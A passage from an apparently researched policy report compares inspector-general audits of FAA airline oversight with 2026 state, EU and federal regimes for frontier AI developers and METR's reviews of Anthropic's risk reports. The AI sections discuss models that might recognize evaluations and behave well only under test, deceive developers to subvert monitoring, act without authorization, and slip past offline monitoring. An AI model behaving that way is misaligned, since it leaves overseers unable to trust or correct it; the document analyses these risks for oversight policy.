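| United, 2026 | The OIG's continuing series; incidents in 2024 | 33 virtual inspections; 22 maintenance providers | Remote inspections replaced visits | Too few staff, little travel money and poor planning | Agreed with 5 of 6, apparently partly with 1 |

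The six audits since 2017 contain 50 recommendations. The FAA agreed with 45 and partly agreed with the other five. Such consistent agreement doesn't help predict which changes the FAA will make or how soon.

Where the FAA only partially agreed with recommendations, the OIG wanted a fixed national requirement and the FAA preferred guidance or local discretion. At American, these recommendations were to require written root causes from airlines and to rewrite the SMS questions. At SkyWest, the FAA resisted a uniform procedure for late data.

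### Tools, skill, access, staffing and willingness to challenge

The audits contain evidence of five different kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Audits that support it | Clearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2010, 2017, American, SkyWest, United | The 2017 risk tool couldn't record how serious a risk was |
| Skill | 2017, Southwest, American, SkyWest, United | Five of 18 inspectors at American's office had no training in root cause analysis |
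| Access | SkyWest, United | Inspectors could see United's records only under the airline's conditions |
| Staffing | 2005, 2010, SkyWest, United | A third of the positions in the United office were vacant |
| Willingness to challenge | Southwest; less clearly Allegiant | Officials let Southwest keep flying aircraft that inspectors believed broke the rules |

An inspector may accept an airline's weak explanation because they lack the skill to recognize it or because they are unwilling to challenge the airline, and the records can look the same either way. A course may help inspectors who can't recognize a weak explanation, but it won't help much if they recognize it and expect a manager to side with the airline.

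Some inspectors at Southwest recognized the problem. One objected to the airline's tolerance for loading errors, and a supervisor wrote that no rule allowed the uninspected aircraft to keep flying. At Allegiant, inspectors proposed suspending a maintenance contractor, but regional officials reduced the penalty. The resistance in these cases came from officials above the inspectors, so training inspectors was unlikely to be enough. The OIG's recommendations on settling disagreements within the FAA address this problem most closely. It made them after the Allegiant audit and had to raise the issue again at SkyWest.

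At the FAA office that oversees American, the team of six that examined the airline's SMS criticized cases their own office had closed. This suggests that inspectors there would challenge the airline when they had the time and a method for doing so. Better training and better questions therefore seem more likely to help at that office than at the one overseeing Southwest.

A staffing shortage can also look like a problem with how inspectors do their work. In 2005 inspectors avoided identifying risks because each one would bring more work, and at United they marked questions "not observable" when the office couldn't send anyone. How the FAA distributes its inspectors matters too. Shepardson reported that the FAA had assigned four inspectors to United's 737s, which make up more than half of the fleet, and three to its much smaller group of 767s. The office had to borrow inspectors from other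 aircraft types to cover the 737s.

Inspectors' access to airline information is a main finding only in the two most recent audits. The problem may be new, or the earlier auditors may not have looked for it. Either way, access will probably matter more from now on. As airlines do more of their safety analysis inside a safety management system (SMS), more of the evidence an inspector needs is in the airline's own files.

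### What became of the recommendations

The OIG closed six of its nine Allegiant recommendations within about a year. The Southwest recommendations took longer. Their last deadline passed in September 2021, but the FAA was still "making progress towards completing each one" when it wrote its plan for addressing the OIG's concerns, after the American audit that October.

The OIG initially rejected what the FAA proposed to do about three recommendations from the American Airlines audit. They had resolved at least two of the three by 31 March 2022, when the OIG listed only five unresolved recommendations across the Transportation Department. Three of those five concerned funding for air traffic modernization and at least one concerned questionable spending by grant recipients, so at most one could have come from the American audit. The disputed recommendation from the Allegiant audit was also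 no longer on the list.

The OIG's list doesn't show which side conceded. The OIG had already said it would accept guidance instead of a binding requirement for written root causes, so the settlement may have been closer to the FAA's position.

Broderick reported on the 2026 United audit that the OIG said the FAA had addressed most of the issues from the earlier audits, but that inspectors still struggled to properly use airlines' SMS data. Bloomberg Government's report on the same audit said the FAA had not yet acted on some of the OIG's advice, going back to 2019, about how the agency reviews an airline's SMS and safety data.

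These accounts are consistent, and the unfinished work is the most important. The FAA can copy old compliance actions into a database and show the OIG the result. Getting hundreds of inspectors to distinguish sound risk assessments from weak ones is much harder, and so is proving that they can. The recommendations that change records and procedures are therefore likely to close first, while the problem the OIG identified in 2022, that the FAA was unprepared, persists.

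Even a closed recommendation may not have solved the problem behind it, as the recurring violations at SkyWest showed.

The department-wide totals are a poor guide to the FAA's progress because they also cover highways, railroads, ports and the department's own finances, and they include new recommendations that no agency has had time to act on. At 31 March 2026 there were 628 open recommendations from 182 audit reports, up from 580 in 174 reports four years earlier, according to the OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Some recommendations stay open for more than a decade; the oldest report with an open recommendation dated from June 2014. The OIG posts the status of each recommendation on a public dashboard.

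### Changes to guidance, training and checklists

Most of the FAA's changes have been to its written guidance. In October 2020 it told inspectors not to accept human error as a root cause, and in June 2022 it told them to link every record of a violation and keep the case open until the correction had worked. The first change came while the OIG was still auditing American, a year before it published the results. The audit may have prompted the change, or the FAA may have reached the same view on its own, since its internal reviews had found similar problems.

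Training has moved more slowly. The FAA planned to begin new courses on root causes and risk assessments by December 2022. In 2026 the OIG was still recommending that the FAA teach its whole inspection workforce about the protections for SMS data. That subject is narrower than evaluating risk assessments, so the recommendation doesn't show that the earlier courses failed. But inspectors can't apply training on evaluating risk assessments if they don't know how to request them.

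The FAA was least willing to change its SMS checklist, and instead offered guidance on using the existing questions more freely. This could work for an experienced inspector, but a new inspector, or one with many overdue inspections, is more likely to answer the questions as written.

The FAA said it had fully or partly adopted most of the National Research Council's 25 recommendations on its staffing model, improving the model's data and software and simplifying the formula. Four years later, the OIG found that the FAA's staffing for United's 737s complied with the agency's own rules but was still too small. The rules for applying the model don't account for the size of the fleet, which limits how much a better model can help.

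### The research on safety culture

The Southwest audit showed that FAA inspectors had serious doubts about the airline's safety culture but no agreed way to assess it. Ordinary guidance couldn't easily solve this problem, and the FAA responded with a three-phase research program, which it described on a web page last updated in December 2023.

Researchers began by reviewing how inspectors dealt with safety culture and recommending improvements. They then developed and tested a new assessment method that uses the "response details" in SAS, where inspectors document the basis for an answer. The researchers revised and expanded these for all seven safety attributes so that inspectors could record concerns about culture during ordinary inspections. In the last phase, they matched the new wording to a safety culture model from the International Atomic Energy Agency so that the FAA would hold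 airlines to the same standard it uses elsewhere in its work on culture.

Suppose an inspector checking a repair hears from two mechanics that supervisors discourage them from reporting mistakes. The repair is fine, so the inspector answers "yes" to the question about it and may never record the mechanics' remark. With suitable response details, the inspector could record it under a standard heading, and a manager could then see whether inspectors at other hangars had heard the same thing.

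This would also partly answer Southwest's complaint that the OIG's references to its culture were unsubstantiated, because a series of dated observations from different hangars is better evidence than an inspector's general impression in an interview.

The FAA described the method without giving any test results. It called the method "poised for future integration" into SAS, so inspectors were apparently not yet using it nearly four years after the Southwest audit. A useful test would check whether two inspectors who visit the same hangar separately record the same concerns. A slower but more useful test would check whether airlines with many recorded concerns later have more violations.

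Better records also wouldn't settle what the FAA is allowed to do with them. The FAA managers who said they couldn't consider Southwest's culture in the Hawaii approval could have given the same answer even with many standardized observations.

The FAA's own culture also matters, given how often its managers overruled inspectors at Southwest. A National Academies committee on aviation safety found in its first report that the FAA's assessment of its internal safety culture was in "a formative state". The FAA planned to survey the culture among its aviation safety employees and to measure how well their voluntary reporting program worked. An inspector could in principle use such a program to report a manager who gives in to an airline, but only if the inspector trusts it.

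### The case for the FAA

The FAA defends collaboration by arguing that people report more of their errors if they don't expect punishment. This is a serious argument, and the OIG has never rejected it. About 60 inspectors can't watch 9,000 mechanics at American, and a fine would have done little to fix a problem like the airline's unclear tire manual.

Cooperation also has a good record outside the inspection offices. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) was formed in 1997 to find risks in safety data and plan how to reduce them. Aviation Week's *Improved U.S. Air Safety Makes Latest FAA Review More Challenging* credits CAST with "arguably" the largest contribution to the improved safety of US airlines.

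In its 2021 report to Congress, the FAA described SAS as part of a much larger effort to use data. Its regional centers receive about 3,200 reports of safety events a month, and its analysts had begun to review these regularly for emerging patterns. In late fiscal year 2017, reviewers noticed a rise in near collisions between drones and piloted aircraft. An FAA team studied the reports alongside drone pilots' exam results, and the agency used the findings to improve the pilots' education and its own surveillance. Risk-based oversight should work this way, with patterns in the data leading the agency to change what it does.

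The report to Congress contains few examples of this kind for airlines. The FAA had reviewed more than 780 suspected new hazards since SAS began and had put more than 1,000 reports and analytical products on a central site. It had also built dashboards that show inspectors which parts of an airline have worsening scores. These examples describe activity, and the FAA didn't say how many of the hazards it had reduced.

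Congress had asked the FAA to describe any case in which it brought forward an airline's recurring review, and the FAA replied that it had not needed to do so in fiscal year 2019. That reply is hard to reconcile with the audits. That year, Southwest discovered 360 major repairs it hadn't known about, on aircraft that were carrying passengers. A national team had evaluated Southwest in the first quarter of that fiscal year, so there was less reason to schedule another review, but a system that sends inspectors where the risk is would surely bring a review forward at least occasionally.

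### What the accident record can show

The best-known argument in the FAA's defense is the accident record. The passenger who died on Southwest Flight 1380 in April 2018 was the first to die in an accident on a Part 121 airline since 12 February 2009, according to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The midair collision over Washington in January 2025 was far worse, but it raised questions mainly about air traffic control and helicopter routes. None of the audits connects a fatal accident to the oversight failures it describes.

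A record this good rules out the idea that US airlines were dangerous in any ordinary sense, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the FAA's oversight of maintenance works, because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that a passenger died in an accident on a US airline once every 20 years on average with good oversight, and once every seven with poor oversight. If accidents are independent, the chance of nine years without such a death is about 64 percent under good oversight and 28 percent under poor oversight. Nine such years therefore favor good oversight by only a little more than two to one, even though the risk under poor oversight is almost three times as high.

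The timing also makes it hard to credit the FAA's current policies. The run without passenger deaths began in 2009, six years before the FAA issued the SMS rule and adopted its compliance policy, and CAST began even earlier. Airplanes, engines and pilot training also improved, and the accident record doesn't show how much they contributed compared with inspections.

### Whether the FAA evaluated its move away from enforcement

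The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the compliance policy in 2020 and found that the FAA had not evaluated whether it was improving safety. No single office was in charge of the program across the agency. FAA officials generally believed, based on examples of its use, that the policy worked. The FAA agreed with the GAO's recommendations, including one to evaluate the policy.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, mainly in response to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Consistent with a section of the act, the FAA set up an executive council and a steering committee to measure the Compliance Program's effectiveness and recommend improvements. The FAA announced this in its plan responding to the Southwest and American audits, but did not give any results or say when they would be available.

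The evaluation would be difficult to do well because the FAA reserves enforcement for reckless or uncooperative operators, who are probably more likely to break the rules again whatever the FAA does. Comparing how often violations recur after compliance actions and after enforcement actions would therefore make enforcement look less effective than it is. The FAA could reduce this bias by comparing similar violations from just before and just after October 2015, when the policy changed. American alone would supply hundreds of cases from each period.

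Such a comparison depends on good records of repeat violations, and the audits show that those records were poor. Inspectors had closed cases without checking corrections, and the SkyWest office had used methods outside FAA guidance. A low recurrence rate might mean that the corrections worked or that nobody had connected the repeats. The OIG's recommendations about linked files are therefore important, because the FAA needs to fix its records before it can know whether its policy works.

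### How far the audit evidence reaches

The OIG found weak FAA oversight of all five airlines it audited individually from 2019 on. It mostly chose airlines that already showed signs of trouble, so these results can't be used to estimate how common weak oversight is across the FAA's airline offices. If the OIG had picked the five at random, the same results would have given 95 percent confidence that more than half of the offices were similarly weak.

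The choice of airlines matters less for judging the effect on passengers than for judging FAA offices in general. Southwest, American and United are three of the four largest US airlines, and SkyWest flies for American, United and the fourth, Delta. Weak oversight of these airlines affects a large share of US passengers, even if the offices overseeing small cargo carriers all do excellent work.

The FAA's national evaluations are closer to a random sample. In 2019, the evaluation teams found problems with regulatory compliance or whole systems in about six in ten of the elements they examined. This suggests that airlines without a hotline complaint or a television investigation also have faults that local inspectors haven't dealt with. But the teams scored the airlines and didn't report whether local inspectors had accepted bad explanations.

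None of the audits since 2019 includes an airline with a good record as a comparison, so the OIG can't show that the practices it criticized are more common at airlines with problems. If inspectors at a trouble-free airline also accept "human error" nine times out of ten, the practice may still be bad, but it would be a less convincing explanation for American's repeated violations. The audits also don't compare the FAA with another country's regulator.

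The audits measure the quality of oversight, and most do not measure the condition of the airplanes. The main exception is the used aircraft at Southwest, because physical inspections eventually showed that many had repairs needing more work. Nobody re-rated the violations that American had called low risk, or went back to United's hangars to find what the virtual inspections had missed. The FAA's finding that United had no significant safety issues is therefore compatible with the OIG's finding that the local office couldn't see enough.

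The audits have outside support, but it is not fully independent. The FAA's internal audit office reached similar conclusions about Southwest, but it reported that its investigators had assisted the OIG throughout the audit. The Senate Commerce Committee also examined Southwest and concluded that the FAA had let dozens of the airline's aircraft fly for years in an "unknown airworthiness condition". The strongest confirmation comes from the six inspectors at American, who examined the airline's files themselves.

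The auditors rely on the FAA for records and interviews, so they could miss anything it withheld. The same Senate committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed an OIG review of the 737 MAX crashes. But the OIG reported no interference by the department and no unreasonable refusal of information in the six-month periods when it published the American and United audits. The OIG also noted that other inspectors general reviewed its auditing practices in 2022 and 2025 and passed it both times. Those reviews are good reason to trust its counts, but they are less relevant to matters of judgement, such as whether "complacency of the Supervisor" can ever be a root cause.

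The findings about tools and guidance apply most widely, because the FAA gives all its airline offices the same tools and guidance. Every office had a risk tool without weights in 2017, and none had guidance on reviewing an airline's risk assessments when the OIG audited Southwest. A skilled inspector could work around these gaps, as the team at American did. The 92 percent rate of inadequate explanations applies only to American's closed compliance actions in those years, and the 33 percent vacancy rate only to the United office.

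The OIG could close much of this gap with a method it has already used. It could select ten FAA offices at random, draw 30 closed compliance actions from each, and check whether the airline identified a cause and whether an inspector confirmed the correction. Those 300 cases, five times as many as it examined at American, would give the first estimate of how common these failures are nationwide. They would also show whether offices overseeing airlines with good records do anything differently.

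## How AI developers' safety processes are checked in 2026

The FAA has a legal right to inspect airlines. Few authorities have a comparable right over frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and the European Union require these companies by law to write safety frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing severe risks from their models and choosing safeguards. Of the three, only the EU explicitly lets officials test a model themselves. Outside evaluators invited by the developers have done much of the detailed checking in 2026.

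### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and California's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

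A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part, though it may report that it used none.

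Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An analysis of the final amendments, written for the California Legislature, shows that lawmakers removed these internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. These changes matter because a company's staff and software may use a powerful model for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

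Nobody has to test whether any of this is true. An August 2025 version of SB 53, summarized by LegiPlex, required annual audits by independent third parties, but the final law doesn't. The late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Employees are still protected, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and they may be the state's best source of information about a developer that doesn't follow its published framework. The law doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to enter a developer's offices or run its models, and it didn't create a team of inspectors.

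The strongest part of SB 53 is that the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin works for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. He criticized Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both have a point, because a company can't safely bind itself in law to every technical detail of a policy it revises often, but the public can then rely on the enforceable document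 only for the minimum.

### New York's RAISE Act

In December 2026, developers are preparing for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that she had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature brought it closer to California's law.

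The two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the other state gives them 15 days. Under the definitions set out by IRMI, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count, so the state will hear about a deceptive model only if the developer's monitoring catches it.

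New York's main addition is an office with power to write rules, housed in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office and the Attorney General will divide enforcement, according to Davis Polk. The office's rules could matter more than anything in the act, since it could ask for details that California does not receive. It probably could not require outside audits, because legislators modeled the final text on California's law, which does not require them.

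The penalties under New York's RAISE Act are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). A company that doesn't file the required disclosures owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

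The act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, and others must show this another way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework and then, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. Both documents go to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may get only summaries. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

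The chapter also calls for independent external evaluators to test a model, which neither state requires. A developer can skip this only if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is generous because few evaluators are qualified, though the developer has to show that it looked.

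The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an interface or the source code. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
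| Must outsiders test the model? | No | No | Under the voluntary code, with exceptions |
| Can officials test it? | No explicit power | No explicit power | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
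| Staff | No dedicated inspectors | New office; the act sets no number | More than 125 in the whole AI Office in 2025 |

For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's largest fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue. A state penalty might still hurt the developer through bad publicity or lawsuits.

The EU's weakness is more likely to be a shortage of staff. The Commission's figure of 125 staff includes people who work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the act, which leaves far fewer to read a safety report of several hundred pages or test a model. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

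### The federal framework for access before release

The US has no federal law equivalent to any of these. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

Events that month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

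The argument for that view is that a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably not refuse a request. But no company has to apply for anything, and the government intervened over Anthropic's models with powers it already had, not with the framework. Developers may still have ended up with much of the burden of licensing and little of its predictability, since an ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what officials test, what result would lead them to object, or whether they treat companies alike.

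Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence separately pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a pledge leaves open who the auditors are, what they may see and whether they may publish their findings.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording, according to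 The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The critics varied in how strongly they objected. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the main bill, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than passing nothing because it would replace so much state law. Calvin thought it had good provisions but set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better.

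A developer that is free to hire any evaluator can choose one that is inexperienced, friendly or eager for repeat business. Requiring a license would let the government exclude such evaluators. But only a handful of organizations can competently assess the most advanced models, and an early licensing system could shut out small nonprofits while admitting large consultancies that know more about compliance than about AI. Congress could avoid some of these problems by regulating the relationship between developers and evaluators instead. It could ban evaluators from holding a stake in the developer, require the developer to disclose its payments to them, and let an official body choose the evaluator.

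The high bar for blocking a model could also undermine the evaluations. Evaluators will rarely be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. They will much more often find that the developer's evidence doesn't justify its confidence, which is roughly what outside reviewers found when they reviewed Anthropic's own report in October.

### Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic published the 186-page public version of its second *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July 2026. A cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

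The argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. The most important ones fit together like this:

- **Ability:** the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning skills they could use without the company noticing.
- **Known problems:** Anthropic expects little harm from the kinds of misalignment it has already found.
- **Unknown problems:** severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely, and Anthropic expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations.
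- **Safeguards:** if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic is less confident of this for misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.

These supports are partly independent, so the conclusion can still hold if one fails. A badly misaligned model does little damage if it isn't very capable, and a capable one might be caught. A reviewer therefore has to assess the strength of each support as well as whether the conclusion is right.

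Anthropic also included a review of the assessment written by its own model, Claude. The review may have caught errors, but it can't reassure anyone who doubts the model. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, could have asked for an external review but had not.

### What METR saw and why it agreed

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR called the review "relatively lightweight". For this review, it worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public one, and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto publication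 or redact any part, but redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, and kept its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. That makes the agreement fragile, because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, while good alignment training and safeguards might hold up.

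In June, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks weren't hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities, and METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Automating research is also a different skill from covert sabotage, so this result supports the ability claim only indirectly.

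### Why the report could not rule out misalignment

Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

This complaint matters even if the answer is right, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 10 percent chance of serious hidden misalignment, and that a well-aligned model passes the tests 95 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 80 percent of the time, because it recognizes tests and behaves well in them, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8.6 percent. If a misaligned model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.2 percent. A reader who sees only the word "passed" can't tell these cases apart. Anthropic listed among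 the report's limitations that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

Examples in the internal version that were withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Much of this monitoring is "offline", meaning that automated systems review a model's actions afterward. Other controls, such as isolating a model from the rest of the network or having someone review its code, are meant to stop an action before it happens. Offline monitoring can catch a slow campaign of sabotage, but it is little use against a single action that can't be undone.

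A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what the monitors miss would help an attacker, and possibly a misaligned model. But a member of the public who read all 186 pages would still have thought too highly of the monitoring. Only an outsider with the internal version could correct that impression, and only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

Anthropic responded directly to the review in its comments before publication. It had also announced five days earlier that it was giving evaluators much more access.

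### More access and more redactions

Under the new arrangement, METR staff get "employee-like access" to Anthropic. Six of them can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

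Three weeks later METR published two assessments, based on extensive non-public data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This was a concern because rapid automated progress could outpace a company's ability to check its models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and in the August report it announced an updated version of its threshold for automated research.

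The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses the restrictions that came with this access. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

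With better access, METR reached conclusions that readers were less able to check. For its October review, it saw one document and published its full write-up. In November, it saw far more material but asked readers to take much of it on trust. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same files might have reached a different view.

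### METR's independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees, as METR has disclosed. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considered METR too small for the job and pointed out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

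The ties are a concern, but METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and the October review was blunt. METR also wasn't paid for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the evaluation, as METR (2026) disclosed.

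When Amodei promised to embed evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the evaluators have less authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. METR can embarrass Anthropic with what Anthropic lets it publish, but it can't make the company do anything.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without authorization. This is a better model than a single company inviting a single evaluator, because a common method lets readers compare developers. But the study covered only one month, and all four companies had volunteered, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

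### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Several researchers have proposed scales for judging how much assurance a phrase like "externally reviewed" should give readers of these documents.

One approach is to grade what the auditor can touch. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes its internal workings, which lets the auditor look for hidden behavior and retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding evidence, such as training methods, internal test results and documents. METR's published reviews of Anthropic have mixed the first and last of these:

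| METR's work on Anthropic | Main evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers, staff interviews | Outside-the-box |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 38 software tasks, a little company information | Mostly black-box |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of running the model with its reasoning visible | Both |
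| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Outside-the-box |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive non-public data | Mainly outside-the-box |

The pilot in the top row, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), shows that access hasn't grown steadily. In some respects METR had more to work with in October 2025 than a year later, when it reviewed the misalignment section from a single document.

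Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and a large group of co-authors proposed a broader scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an outsider can be in an audit's result. That depends on access, but also on how long the audit lasts and how much of the company it covers. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Audits at higher levels cover more of the company's internal information and practices. At level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Countries might want that much certainty before relying on a treaty. Brundage and his co-authors recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected the top levels to need new technical methods.

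On that scale, METR's tests of Mythos 5 and 5.1 look like level 1 or slightly less, since they were brief and METR called both preliminary. The embedded team meets some of the requirements for level 2, since it has people on site and can see how the company works internally. Whether it reaches level 2 depends on how long the arrangement lasts and whether the team can choose what to examine. Nothing published so far comes near level 3 or 4. METR has relied heavily on scores, documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, and a company determined to mislead it could have left out the worst ones.

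The scale would be most useful in law, where "third-party evaluators" can currently mean anyone from people who ran a model for a week to people who spent months inside the company. California and New York could keep their current transparency reports and also require each developer to state which level its outside reviews had reached.

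## Which airline audit findings apply to AI regulators

The FAA and the new AI regulators both require companies to assess their own risks, and must then decide how much to trust the results. The airline audits show in detail how a regulator can get that decision wrong. How much AI regulators can learn from them depends on whether the FAA failed for reasons that also apply to AI, and on what else protects the public when oversight is weak.

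### Comparisons between aviation and AI

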